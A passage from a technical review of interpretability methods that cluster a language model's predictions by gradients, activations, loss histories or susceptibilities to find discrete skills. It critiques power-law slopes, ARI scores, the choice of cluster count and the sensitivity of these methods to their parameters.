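Rare subtasks also had very few samples. If the network solved every subtask equally well, the most common one would supply about 3,450 of the 10,000 samples and the 100th most common about five. From roughly the 340th onwards, the expected number of samples per subtask would be below one.

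The slope is a poor measure of success because it depends only on cluster sizes. Shuffling the true labels among the samples would leave the slope at −1.4, but the ARI would average 0. A clustering with the wrong slope could still group most pairs of samples correctly. Michaud and colleagues knew every sample's subtask, but they reported the similarity table and the slope, not an agreement score.

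The test was also easier than text in one respect, because the control bit identifies the skill each input needs. For language models, the team left out the gradients of the parameters that translate tokens into vectors, partly because these may reflect the input more than the computation. For the parity network, they used all the parameters, including the weights attached to the control bits. Such a weight has a nonzero gradient only when its bit is on, so the gradients of two samples from the same subtask overlap at those weights regardless of what the network has learned. This direct effect is probably small, because about 51 bits are on in a typical input, and two samples share about 26 of them if they come from the same subtask and 25 if they don't.

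### A toy model with no network

Michaud and colleagues replaced the gradients with random vectors to study the error in the slope. Their toy model has 1,000 subtasks, and the i-th contains 1000/i^α tokens, rounded down. With α = 1, the sizes are 1,000, 500, 333 and so on, totalling 7,069 tokens. Each subtask has a centre, a vector of d entries drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. A token's vector is its subtask's centre plus independent noise with standard deviation σ in every entry. The team tried d = 30, 100 and 1,000; σ = 0, 0.5 and 2; and K = 100, 200 and 500.

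The difficulty of each setting follows from a short calculation. Let two tokens from one subtask have vectors m + σe and m + σe′, where m is the centre and e and e′ are the noise. In their dot product, the terms that contain noise average to zero, which leaves the squared length of m, about d. The squared length of each token's vector is about d(1 + σ²). The expected cosine is therefore about

1 / (1 + σ²)

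which is 0.8 for σ = 0.5 and 0.2 for σ = 2. Tokens from different subtasks have an average cosine of 0, but chance spreads their cosines around it with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. The table gives the cosine within a subtask as a multiple of this spread.

| Noise σ | Cosine within a subtask | d = 30 (spread 0.18) | d = 100 (spread 0.10) | d = 1,000 (spread 0.03) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5.5 | 10 | 32 |
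| 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 8 | 25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2 | 6.3 |

In the worst case, with d = 30 and σ = 2, about 14 per cent of unrelated token pairs have a cosine above 0.2. When a subtask has ten tokens, each one resembles around 1,000 unrelated tokens more closely than it resembles a typical one of the other nine. With d = 1,000, unrelated pairs almost never reach 0.2, so the cosines contain enough information to distinguish most tokens in the same subtask from unrelated ones.

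However, the setting with d = 1,000 and σ = 2 looked most like the language model. With K = 200, its curve of cluster sizes sagged in the middle and fell sharply at the end, as the curves from real gradients did. Chance resemblance can't be the main problem in that setting, and two other problems remain.

High background similarity affects both the toy model and QDG. The toy model uses 1 plus the cosine as its link weight, so the weight is about 1 between unrelated tokens and about 1.2 between related ones. QDG's angular similarity has even less contrast at this noise level, with 0.5 for unrelated tokens and 0.56 for related ones.

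Many subtasks are also too small to find. Half of the 1,000 subtasks contain a single token, and another 167 contain two. No algorithm can recover a group from one member. The largest K was 500, so even a perfect algorithm would have had to merge subtasks.

This loss would barely lower the ARI, because the largest subtask accounts for about 61 per cent of the token pairs that belong together. If an algorithm recovered the 499 largest subtasks exactly and put the remaining tokens in one leftover cluster, its ARI would be 0.93, even though it had lost just over half of the subtasks. A test with planted skills therefore needs a score for each skill as well as an overall one.

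### Reading a slope from many values of K

The slope of a single curve depends on K and on the range of ranks measured. Michaud and colleagues therefore plotted the curves for many values of K together and measured the slope of their envelope, which is their shared outer edge. In the toy model, the envelope had a steady slope over a fairly wide range. They then fixed d at 1,000 and σ at 2 and varied α from 0.8 to 1.5. The envelope's slope followed the true exponent with an error of about 0.2. They took 0.2 as the minimum uncertainty for their measurement on text, but the error on the parity task was larger, at 0.3.

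This method assumes that, for every rank, some value of K produces a cluster of about the right size and the other values produce clusters that are too small. It also assumes that clustering real gradients produces the same kinds of errors as clustering the toy vectors. The team chose those vectors because one of the resulting curves looked right.

An envelope can also produce a power law that none of the partitions has. If an algorithm cuts n tokens with no underlying groups into K equal clusters, the curve for that K is a flat line at height n/K that ends at rank K. Across all values of K, the ends of these lines fall on the curve size = n/rank, which has a slope of exactly −1. Other patterns of cluster sizes give the same slope if they keep their shape as K grows. This bias towards −1 may partly explain why the parity task gave −1.1 instead of −1.4.

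The toy results show that the envelope does carry information about the true exponent. But the exponent that the theory predicts for language, −1.083, is very close to what equal cuts would produce, so a slope near that value would be weak evidence for it. (The slope measured on text was about −1.24.)

### Telling two authors apart

Gradient clustering scored much better in work on mathematical reasoning, with an F1 of 98.7 per cent according to *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026). That paper, which splits the gradients of training documents into shared directions, cites the work as confirming that gradient clustering "reliably recovers functional groupings". F1 combines the share of a group's members that a method finds with the share of its picks that are correct, and a perfect score is 100 per cent.

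The original result is narrower than this suggests. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan, 2025) reports an experiment on worked maths solutions written by two models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to compute one gradient for each complete solution, compressed the gradients by random projection, and clustered them. The 98.7 per cent figure measures how well the clusters matched which model wrote each solution.

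So there were only two true groups, distinguished by which model wrote the solution. Two models trained by different companies may differ in phrasing, layout and length throughout a solution, and a gradient for the whole solution adds up these differences over many tokens. QDG, by contrast, has to sort single tokens into hundreds of groups. The result shows that an algorithm can recover a real difference from gradients without labels, but it is weak evidence that the same would work for a few hundred skills, some of them rare.

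Wu and colleagues also clustered an ordinary set of maths solutions with no known groups. They trained a model to treat each cluster as a separate style of reasoning and to divide its attempts evenly between the styles, which raised the chance that at least one attempt was right by up to 10 per cent. This improvement does not prove that the clusters match real differences in reasoning, because a random division can help too. In their experiments on a number puzzle, where the true groups were two search strategies, dividing the training data at random sometimes improved results, though not more than the true division did.

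In a similar test with four known sources, the clusters did not match the source labels. Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025), in *GradientSpace*, mixed 3,000 examples each of finance, creative writing, code and mathematics. Their method produced seven clusters, some of which combined material from different sources. One grouped programming words such as "function" and "return" with "price" and "number". They considered the mismatch a success because, in their view, gradients reflect how a model learns, while the labels only record where the data came from.

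They may be right, since a source is not a skill, and calculating a price may well resemble running a function. But if both a match and a mismatch with the labels count as confirming the method, the labels can't be used to test it. Their stronger evidence is that specialised models trained on the clusters scored 59.1 per cent on the mixture with Llama-2-7B, compared with 38.3 per cent for random clusters and 53.3 per cent for clusters based on the meaning of the input. This supports using gradients rather than those alternatives to cluster data for training, but doesn't show that seven is the right number.

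### Checking that the planted skills are separate

Testing a clustering method on planted skills assumes that the model actually treats those skills differently. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, checked this before clustering. For each of four tasks, including adding numbers and recalling which object is in which box, they found a circuit, the small part of the model that reproduces its behaviour on that task. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit recovered 92 per cent of the model's performance on addition, but on the box task it did worse than the baseline with no circuit. The box circuit recovered only 12 per cent of the model's performance on addition.

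They then clustered examples, without using labels, by how much each connection in the model contributed to the answer, and found a circuit for each cluster. Across the four tasks and three models, circuits for different clusters showed different patterns in how well they reproduced the model's behaviour. This is better support for the clusters than a match with labels alone, because it checks them against the model itself. But a cluster may contain more than one mechanism even if a single circuit works well on it. When the team built one circuit from an equal mix of addition and box examples, it recovered 92 per cent of the model's performance on addition and 70 per cent on the box task.

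Results within a task were less clear. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of each task, for example by changing the sentence structure or the number of people mentioned, and tested whether the circuit for one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. It is hard to say whether a clustering should split or pool the variants in the 86 pairs, because one circuit works on both variants and the other doesn't. The team treats its clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms.

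Even a simple task with planned skills can contain a group that nobody planned. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, trained a two-layer transformer on addition and division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. They made many slight changes to the model's parameters and measured which examples' losses rose and fell together. A map of the examples showed two clear groups, one for each operation, and a small third group of divisions of zero by another number. The answer to these is always zero, so the model may well have a shortcut for them. A score based on the two planned skills would count the third group as an error, even though it may describe the model more accurately. The two operations used separate vocabularies, which makes them easier to tell apart.

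Some tests use tasks whose true similarity varies by degree. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) describes a test with eight artificial tasks, each a different weighted mixture of ten hidden features, so the true similarity of any two was known. Gradient similarity correlated with true similarity at 0.63, accounting for about 40 per cent of the variation. It was informative, but grouping tasks by it would often put the boundaries in the wrong place.

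### Skills that overlap

Most tokens in text probably need several skills, which may be the hardest problem in text. The parity test avoids this problem, but later versions of the task include it. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) adds subtasks that build on others. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* describes a version with 32 tasks, each combining a private parity with one that several tasks share. In the example it highlights, the loss falls once when the network learns the private part and again when it learns the shared part. A partition could group such tasks by the shared skill or separate them by the private one, and either would correctly describe part of what the network does.

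Methods that let an example belong to several groups suit such tasks better. In three-digit addition, clustering plain loss histories finds the position of the digit but misses carrying. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* recovers carrying by first splitting the loss into directions. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* also tests a small transformer that learns to write numbers in words, turning 346 into "three hundred forty six". The team extracted overlapping candidate quanta from the training gradients and used them to build a simplified copy of the model. Of the copy's 39 components, 23 matched a known property of the task, or a pair of properties, with an F1 above 0.7 on new examples.

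The number of candidate quanta still depended on a setting. The team found 13 when each new quantum had to explain at least 3 per cent of the original variation in its layer, and 22 in a finer analysis of the same model. Even for number naming, which follows a short list of known rules, the rules did not determine the granularity.

These experiments make it reasonable to expect that clustering would find skills in text if they were few, common and clearly separate. They can't show that text contains such skills, because in each case the researchers built the separation into the task. Success on these tasks would be most informative if the same method then found no clusters in text, since that would suggest that text contains no such skills. QDG can't produce that result, because it always returns K clusters.

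## What happens when the number of clusters changes

With every clustering method, the researcher chooses the number of clusters, K, directly or indirectly. If a language model has a definite set of skills, trying many values of K might reveal it. The clusters might fit the data much better at one value than at neighbouring values, or stay nearly the same over a range of values.

### Cluster sizes on real text

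*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* reports the sizes of QDG's clusters for many values of K, since the team had no reason to prefer one. They measured the slope of the envelope of all the size curves, as in the toy model. Between the 100th and the 1,000th largest cluster, the slope was about −1.24, compared with the theory's prediction of −1.083. The team put the uncertainty of the measurement at 0.2 or more, so they considered the gap within the margin of error and called the match very rough.

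The match is weak support for discrete skills, because with such a wide margin, theories that disagree widely about how models improve would all have passed this test. The predicted slope is −(1 + α), where α is the exponent that describes how loss falls as a model learns more quanta. A slope of −1.24 implies an α of 0.24, almost three times the 0.083 that the team measured from the loss itself. A margin of 0.2 either way allows any α from 0.04 to 0.44. Doubling the number of quanta removes about 3 per cent of the remaining removable loss if α is 0.04, and about 26 per cent if it is 0.44.

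The clusters at these ranks are also small. Among 10,000 tokens, the 100th largest cluster can have at most 100 members and the 1,000th at most 10. If the envelope starts at 100 tokens at rank 100, it falls to 8.3 tokens at rank 1,000 with the predicted slope and to 5.8 with the measured slope. Splitting the tokens into 1,000 equal clusters, regardless of skill, would give 10. The comparison therefore depends on a range of about four tokens per cluster, from 5.8 to 10.

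The match looks worse once the method's known bias is taken into account. On the parity task, QDG's slope was too shallow by 0.3. If the error on text had the same size and direction, the true slope would be about −1.54, well outside the margin around the prediction. The error on text may be different, but the parity task is the only test on a trained network with known skills, and it gives no reason to expect that correcting the error would bring the slope closer to the prediction.

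Even an exact match would have other explanations. Most QDG clusters consist of predictions of a single token, and word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow a power law with an exponent near −1 (Zipf's law). Clusters that mostly group predictions by token could therefore have a similar slope whether or not the model learns in discrete units. The theory also concerns how often skills are useful across all text, while the team clustered only easy predictions and removed many copying cases.

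As on the parity task, the slope depends only on cluster sizes, so it can't show whether tokens that QDG groups together at K = 400 stay together at K = 800. Computing the conditional entropy of each clustering given the other would test this.

### Rules for choosing K

Statisticians have several rules for choosing K from the data. The elbow method plots the total squared distance between the points and their cluster centres against K. The total falls as K rises, and the researcher looks for a bend after which extra clusters reduce it only slightly. The silhouette method scores each point by comparing a, its average distance to the other points in its cluster, with b, its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, and the researcher chooses the K with the highest average score.

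The eigengap rule for spectral clustering uses the eigenvalues of the matrix that encodes the links. Each eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix stretches or shrinks one of its eigenvectors. In the usual form of the matrix, a network made of K unconnected pieces has exactly K eigenvalues equal to 0. If weak links join the pieces, K eigenvalues are close to 0 and the next one is clearly larger, so the researcher looks for this gap to choose the number of clusters.

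QDG's angular similarities would make that gap hard to see. The earlier example had 400 clusters of 25 tokens, with a cosine of 0.5 inside each cluster and 0 between clusters. If the links are cosines, the first 400 eigenvalues are 0 and the next is 0.96, so the rule finds the right number. If the links are angular similarities, the first eigenvalue is 0, the next 399 are about 0.9991 and the rest are about 0.9999. The gap after the 400th is then about 1,200 times smaller than the gap after the first, and noise in real gradients could easily hide it.

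Researchers tried the elbow and silhouette methods on language models before QDG existed. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) clustered the activations of about 210,000 words from news articles, separately for each layer of the model. Their algorithm starts with every word in its own cluster. It then repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the total squared distance within clusters, until K clusters remain.

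Neither rule gave reliable results, so they chose K = 1,000 by looking at cluster sizes, to avoid having many clusters with more than 1,000 tokens or many with fewer than five different words. This is a reasonable way to get clusters that people can read, but the limits are based on readability and could be applied just as easily to data without any natural groups.

Human judgement didn't single out 1,000 as the right number of clusters either. Three annotators examined 279 clusters from BERT's last layer and found 243 of them (87 per cent) meaningful. They also considered whether a cluster would still make sense if merged with its sibling, the cluster next to it in the tree of mergers, and decided that 142 of 187 clusters (76 per cent) would. For example, clusters of American and British rock bands could merge into one of rock bands. Many clusters in a coarser partition would therefore also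 have looked meaningful.

In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (2022), Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues applied the same approach to seven models and explained how the elbow and silhouette rules failed. The elbow curve never levelled off as K increased, even when many clusters had fewer than five words. The silhouette score was best at K = 10, which would have averaged about 25,000 word occurrences per cluster. The team tried values of K from 200 to 1,600 in steps of 200 and settled on 1,000 as a compromise.

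They also said that their findings, which were about layers, were not sensitive to K. They counted a cluster as aligned with a human category, such as nouns or words with a certain suffix, if at least 90 per cent of its words belonged to that category. Clusters based on spelling were more common in the lower layers, and those based on grammar in the middle and higher ones. These trends looked much the same with 600 clusters as with 1,000. That supports their conclusion about layers, but it doesn't show that the clusters themselves were insensitive to K, because different clusters could produce the same counts.

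Comparing the members of the clusters would not have been a strict test either, because the algorithm builds coarse partitions by merging the clusters in finer ones. Going from 1,000 clusters to 600 takes 400 mergers, which can involve at most 800 of the original clusters. At least 200 must therefore stay unchanged, and each of the others must be wholly contained in a larger cluster. A stricter test would use an algorithm that starts from scratch for each K.

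Alignment scores are also a poor guide to the best K, because small clusters match categories more easily. Sajjad and colleagues point out that a cluster containing only "good" and "great" will count as a match for adjectives. If 40 per cent of all words are nouns, two words chosen at random will both be nouns 16 per cent of the time, but five will all be nouns only about 1 per cent of the time. A larger K can therefore raise the score without revealing anything new about the model.

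How well clusters match human categories also depends on how detailed those categories are. When the team merged narrow grammatical tags, such as those for singular and plural nouns, into broader ones, the share of clusters in one version of BERT that matched a part of speech rose from 13 to 42 per cent, even though the clusters had not changed.

### Searching for well-separated groups

Some newer methods don't ask for K at all. Gordon and colleagues obtained their 510 clusters in Pythia-14M by searching for one well-separated group at a time among 780,000 tokens:

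1. Rescale the susceptibilities so that all 32 measured components of the model have the same average and spread. Then subtract each token's own average.
2. Link each token to its 45 nearest neighbours, with stronger links for closer ones. Adjust the distances for how crowded the area around each token is.
3. Pick an unvisited token at random as a starting point. Follow a random walk along the links that jumps back to the start with a probability of 0.001 at each step, and rank the tokens by how often the walk would reach them. The calculation is approximate, and gives a rank to roughly 10,000 tokens.
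4. Go down the ranking and stop where the tokens so far form the set with the lowest conductance.
5. If this set contains more than 99 per cent of the ranked tokens, treat them all as part of the dense main body of the data and set them aside. If it has fewer than 20 tokens, set aside only the starting token. Otherwise, save the set as a cluster and mark its tokens as visited.
6. Repeat until less than 0.1 per cent of the tokens remain unvisited.

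The search outputs the number of clusters, 510, but that number depends on the search settings. In the published steps, the 99 per cent rule acts as a separation threshold. Since each walk ranks only about 10,000 tokens, the search can't return a cluster much larger than that. A broad skill covering 50,000 tokens could appear only in pieces or as part of the main body.

Very small skills are also hard to find. A token in a group of 20 can have at most 19 neighbours inside the group, so at least 26 of its 45 nearest neighbours must be outside. The group will then look poorly separated even if its members are very similar to each other and unlike everything else. The examples Gordon and colleagues describe range from 60 tokens (dashes used as separators) to 7,071 (prepositions).

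These limits are numbers of tokens, so the result also depends on how much text the researcher samples. A skill needed once in every 50,000 tokens would have about 16 examples in this data set, which is below the minimum. In a sample ten times larger, it would have about 156 and could form a cluster, so the number of clusters could change even if the model stayed the same.

The search's ability to leave tokens out is an important advantage over QDG. Its 510 clusters average 976 members, so they cover at most 64 per cent of the tokens, and less if they overlap. The remaining tokens are in the main body or isolated. Some of them may depend on several skills at once, and forcing those into clusters would misrepresent them. Because the search can leave out most of the data, it could in principle find few clusters or none, so the clusters it does find are better evidence than those from a method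 that must always return K clusters.

### Replacing K with a distance

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) uses a distance threshold instead of a chosen number of clusters, K. The method groups tokens by their activations at one layer of a model. To set the threshold, it takes a sample of activations, subtracts their common centre, scales each one to the same length and measures the cosine distances between pairs. The researcher chooses a percentile of these distances as the threshold. At the 1st percentile, for example, 1 per cent of the pairs are closer together than the threshold.

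The method then processes a stream of activations. Each activation joins the region of its nearest exemplar, a stored activation that represents the region, if that exemplar is within the threshold. Otherwise, the activation becomes the exemplar of a new region. Exemplars never move, so the order of the stream affects the result. In the main experiments, the method stops when a full batch of 16,384 activations creates no new region.

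Rumbelow built five sets of regions from layer 20 of an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, an openly released Google model with about 2 billion parameters. Rumbelow tested them on AxBench, a benchmark that measures how well a method detects 500 concepts, such as debugging tools or biographical information. For each concept, Rumbelow chose the region that best separated 72 texts with the concept from 72 without it, then tested that region on another 72 texts. The score is the probability that a random text with the concept ranks above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. A region can be represented by the average of its members or by its exemplar.

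| Percentile | Regions | Score with averages | Score with exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 226 | 0.889 | 0.866 |
| 4 | 686 | 0.919 | 0.864 |
| 2 | 2,037 | 0.915 | 0.842 |
| 1 | 5,796 | 0.937 | 0.832 |
| 0.5 | 18,674 | 0.930 | 0.914 |

Each time the percentile halves, the number of regions roughly triples, with no sign of levelling off. This is weaker evidence against natural groups than it seems. If groups were well separated, few pairs would lie within some range of distances, and the number of regions would stay nearly constant across that range. A percentile counts pairs, so it skips such a range, and the sweep could have missed a plateau that a sweep over plain distances would have shown.

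The score changes little with the number of regions. With averages, it is highest at 5,796 regions, but tripling that number lowers it by only 0.007. From 686 regions to 18,674, a 27-fold increase, the score stays between 0.915 and 0.937 and doesn't rise or fall steadily. Rumbelow built each set once, with the same seed, so some of these small differences might disappear with another stream order.

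A shallow optimum is convenient for detecting concepts, because the exact number of regions hardly matters, but disappointing for counting the model's skills. If the model had about 6,000 equally distinct skills, we might expect the score to drop sharply when the method merged them into 2,000 regions or split them into 18,000. It fell by only 0.022 with 2,000 regions and 0.007 with 18,000.

However, the test may be too insensitive to rule out a true number of skills. It uses only the direction that represents each region, not the region's borders. If the method splits one skill into three regions, their directions may still be almost the same, and each may detect the concept about as well. A larger set of regions also provides more candidates, which can raise the score even if the extra regions have no special meaning. The concepts come from descriptions of features in a sparse autoencoder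 (SAE), a network trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few learned features, so the benchmark favours whatever level of detail suits those descriptions.

The best number of regions is different under other measures. With exemplars instead of averages, 5,796 regions give the worst score in the table and 18,674 give the best. In a separate test on layer 12 of the base model, Rumbelow trained classifiers to predict attributes of a text, such as its topic, from the share of its tokens in each region. Their accuracy, relative to a classifier given the full activations, rose from 82 per cent with 203 regions to 90.5 per cent with 20,295. There was no peak at an intermediate number, which is what we would expect if finer regions simply preserve more information.

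Whether a few broad regions or many narrow ones match SAE features better depends on the direction of the comparison. The share of regions that closely matched some feature fell from 20 per cent with 203 regions to 11 per cent with 20,295, while the share of features that closely matched some region rose from 0.3 to 6.7 per cent.

The number of regions also depends on the text. With the same threshold at layer 12, Rumbelow found 42 regions for code, 62 for mathematics and 73 for chat. The differences may reflect how many distinct ways the model has of handling each kind of text, but the three streams also ended at different points, because each ran only until new regions stopped appearing.

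A small experiment with known answers shows why one number of clusters may never be enough. Rumbelow wrote 300 prompts, each with a number, a colour in brackets and a second colour, such as "40 (blue) red". With three colours, there were six possible ordered pairs. Three regions matched the final colour with an ARI of 1. Seven regions matched the ordered pairs with an ARI of 0.99, but the final colour with only 0.56. Both groupings describe something real about the prompts, so the best number of regions depends on which one the researcher scores against. With 29 regions, the ARI fell to 0.46 for the ordered pairs and 0.21 for the final colour, so an overly fine partition is easy to notice when the answers are known.

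Rumbelow suggests that as the number of clusters, K, increases, regions divide first by the features with the most weight in each activation, and then by lighter ones. Suppose a model represents ten colours, two languages and three grammatical roles, for a total of 15 features. A coarse partition might have ten regions, one per colour. A finer one might have 20, separating French and English colour words, and the finest would have 60, one for each combination of colour, language and role. None of these partitions has a separate region for each of the 15 features. If skills combine in this way, increasing K produces a longer list of combinations but never a list of the individual skills.

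### Choosing K by stability

A researcher could instead look for the K whose clusters change least when the data or the seed changes. Miller and Alexander (2025), in *Moving Past Single Metrics*, tried this on 30,000 short biographies from political Twitter accounts. They clustered whole texts rather than a model's predictions, but they represented each text with 384 numbers from a language model, MiniLM. They fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as overlapping bell-shaped clouds, for every K from 1 to 20.

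For each number of clusters, K, they repeated the clustering 100 times on a random 80 per cent of the biographies, 100 times on a random 80 per cent of the 384 dimensions and 100 times with a new seed. They compared each result with the original using adjusted mutual information (AMI), which measures how much information two partitions share, corrected for chance. It is about 0 for unrelated partitions and 1 for identical ones. Agreement was nearly flat beyond ten clusters. It dipped slightly at three clusters in two of the tests, but the dip was within one standard deviation of the scores at other values of K. On stability alone, they therefore had no strong reason to reject any K.

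Miller and Alexander interpret this as a sign that the clusters capture intrinsic structure in the data. But according to stability theory, almost any K could look stable with 30,000 items, even if the data had no groups. The same tests could distinguish these explanations only if they showed lower agreement on data without groups.

They also compared the partitions at successive values of K and found an AMI of around 0.7 to 0.8. They conclude that new clusters typically form when existing ones split. Most new clusters did get most of their members from a single earlier cluster, but the AMI suggests that splitting was not the only change. If one of ten equal clusters split in half between K = 10 and K = 11 and nothing else changed, the AMI would be about 0.985. Many biographies must also have moved between clusters, so adding a single cluster can change the membership of several others.

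They advise choosing K by weighing how informative the clusters are against the effort of understanding more of them. That works for a few broad themes in a set of biographies, where a person can read the clusters at every K and see what each extra one adds. It would be much harder for QDG, where a person would have to compare hundreds of clusters at each K.

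## What happens when the similarity measure, layer or parameter set changes

Two researchers who agree on the number of clusters, K, can still get different clusters from the same model if they compare predictions in different ways. Each way of comparing predictions amounts to a hypothesis about when two predictions use the same skill.

Suppose a model predicts a closing bracket in one text and a closing quotation mark in another. It may use the same attention heads to find the opening mark, so a method that compares heads could group the two predictions together. A method that compares activations in late layers could separate them because the predicted tokens differ. If the model learned to close brackets long before it learned to close quotations, a method that compares loss histories would also separate them. The two predictions could reasonably be counted as one skill or as two.

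Each method can also group predictions that have little to do with each other:

| What the method compares | Two predictions are alike if | What it could wrongly join |
|---|---|---|
| Loss gradients | The same small parameter changes would help both | Predictions of one token for different reasons |
| Loss histories | The model improved on both at the same time | Separate skills that the model happened to learn together |
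| Susceptibilities | The same components respond to both | Skills that use the same components for different purposes |
| Activations at one layer | The model is in a similar state at that layer | Texts that share a strong feature, such as their topic |
| Meaning of the output | A separate model rates the outputs as similar | Answers that the model reaches in different ways |

### The parameters that QDG leaves out

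For language models, Michaud and colleagues used QDG to compare gradients only for the parameters in the attention and MLP layers. They left out the embedding table (which turns tokens into vectors), the unembedding table (which turns the final activation into a score for each possible next token) and the layer-norm parameters (which rescale activations between layers). The model, now called Pythia-70M, has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, and each table stores 512 numbers per token. The two tables therefore contain about 51.5 million parameters, compared with 19 million in the rest of the model, so the comparison excluded almost three quarters of the parameters.

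The team had two reasons for dropping the tables. Their gradients are very long, and they may reflect the input and output more than the computation in between. The second reason holds up if we work out the gradients. In the embedding table, only the rows for tokens in the context have nonzero gradients, so two contexts overlap there only if they share tokens. In the unembedding table, the gradient for the row of token v is

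(p_v − 1) a if v is the correct token, and p_v a otherwise

where p_v is the probability that the model gave to v, and a is the final activation. If the model is confident and correct, and spreads the remaining probability over many tokens, the largest entries are all in the row of the correct token. Two predictions of different tokens then barely overlap in this table, however similar the computation behind them.

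The overall cosine combines every group of parameters. If g and h are the gradients for two predictions, and g_B and h_B are their parts in group B, then

cos(g, h) = Σ w_B cos(g_B, h_B), with w_B = |g_B| |h_B| / (|g| |h|)

where |g| is the length of g. Suppose the unembedding table accounts for half of the squared length of both gradients. If two predictions have a cosine of 0.6 in the rest of the model and 0 in the table, their overall cosine is 0.3. Keeping the table could therefore have broken up the cluster of number sequences, whose members predict different numbers. By dropping it, Michaud and colleagues in effect assumed that one skill can have many different outputs.

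Leaving out the unembedding table's gradients doesn't entirely remove the influence of the output. The gradients in the attention and MLP layers still depend on which token was correct, because they are computed by passing the output error backwards through that table. This may be part of the reason most QDG clusters consist of predictions of a single token.

The case for dropping the layer-norm parameters is weaker. Their gradients seemed to contain less information about clusters in toy experiments, but the paper doesn't report those results. It also doesn't compare the clusters with and without any of the excluded gradients, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison since. The parity test doesn't provide one, because it included all the parameters. Nobody appears to have checked whether gradients from the early layers would give the same clusters as gradients from the late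 ones.

### Splitting a loss history

A prediction's loss history adds up the effects of every skill it depends on, even if the model learned those skills at different times. POLCA, the method in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, separates these effects by splitting each change in loss along directions in parameter space:

1. Save copies of the model during training. At regular intervals, find the direction in which the average loss curves most sharply, leaving out directions already in the set.
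2. For each token x and direction b, estimate how much the model's movement along b changed the loss on x between one copy and the next.
3. Add up these changes over training, which gives each token a separate loss history for each direction.
4. Discard any direction along which the average loss rose. For each remaining direction, discard the tokens whose own loss rose.
5. Cluster the histories for each direction separately. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, looks for dense groups and can leave outliers out.

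The estimate in step 2 is approximately

(b · ∇L(x; θ_t)) × (b · (θ_{t+1} − θ_t))

plus a small correction for curvature. The first factor is the slope of the token's loss along b, and the second is how far the parameters θ moved along b between times t and t + 1. Because each direction has its own clusters, a token can belong to several clusters at once.

The team first tested POLCA on a 9-million-parameter model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Using 5,000 output digits and 50 directions, they looked for clusters of digits that depend on a carry from the previous column. They also looked for hidden breakthroughs, meaning clusters whose fastest acceleration came after the average loss had flattened.

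| Histories clustered | Carries in the purest cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 51% | 0% |
| Change in plain loss at each step | 52% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual parameters | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA, random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA, directions of sharpest curvature | 97% | 36% |

The 51 per cent for plain loss is about what we would expect from sorting the digits by column alone. If the digits of the two numbers are random, 45 per cent of sums carry into the tens column and 49.5 per cent carry into the hundreds.

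The random-direction result is the most useful for judging stability. The purest carry cluster was nearly as pure as with the chosen directions, but it contained 66 per cent of the carries instead of 74. POLCA therefore still seems to find the carrying skill after a large change in how it splits the loss. Most of the hidden breakthroughs disappear, however, so conclusions about when the model learned something depend much more on the choice of directions.

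These percentages are for each method's best cluster, and splitting the loss 50 ways gives a method more chances to find a pure one. But the split by individual parameters used the 50 largest parameters and reached only 79 per cent, so extra chances are probably not the whole explanation.

The second experiment used 12,600 tokens and 30 directions to study a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Clustering the plain loss histories found only one simple skill, which was continuing multi-token nouns. POLCA found a similar cluster and several others. One contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss on noun phrases that rename the noun before them moved opposite to the loss on similar phrases in other roles, such as items in a list.

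After discarding four directions, the team found that 22 of the remaining 26 had at least one cluster with a simple label. They based labels on the parts of speech of the predicted token and the three tokens before it, and counted a label as simple if one or two parts of speech covered at least 70 per cent of the cluster at a given position. A random set of English tokens would rarely pass this test, so most of these directions probably sort tokens by something real. However, predictions can share a part of speech without sharing a mechanism. In the addition task, the team could confirm from the known rules that splitting the loss was an improvement, but for English the evidence is that people can describe more of the clusters.

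The change of measure also affected which tokens the team clustered. In the English experiment, step 4 removed about 53 per cent of the tokens for an average direction, and HDBSCAN then removed outliers. POLCA therefore produces many clusterings, each of a different subset of tokens, and a single ARI cannot be used to compare them with a QDG partition.

### Susceptibilities and the common direction

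Susceptibilities depend on how the researcher alters the model. The susceptibility of a component C to token y in context x is

χ = −Cov[φ_C(w), ℓ_xy(w) − L(w)]

The covariance is over many altered copies w of the trained parameters, ℓ_xy is the loss on the token, L is the average loss, and φ_C is the rise in L when only the parameters of C change.

Gordon and colleagues drew these perturbed copies of the model from a distribution that favours low average loss, so the parameters move less in directions that would damage the model. To test whether this matters, they repeated the analysis with plain Gaussian noise, which moves the parameters equally far, on average, in every direction. They kept the model, tokens and clustering algorithm the same.

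The new susceptibilities had only a low to moderate correlation with the originals. A single direction explained 87 per cent of their variance, compared with 71 per cent for the originals. A likely reason is that plain noise often moves the parameters in steep directions, where many losses rise together whichever component changes. The different components then give nearly the same information about each token.

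| | Samples shaped by the loss | Plain Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Variance along the main direction | 71% | 87% |
| Clusters | 510 | 288 |
| Average cluster size | 976 | 567 |
| Most tokens the clusters could cover | 64% | 21% |
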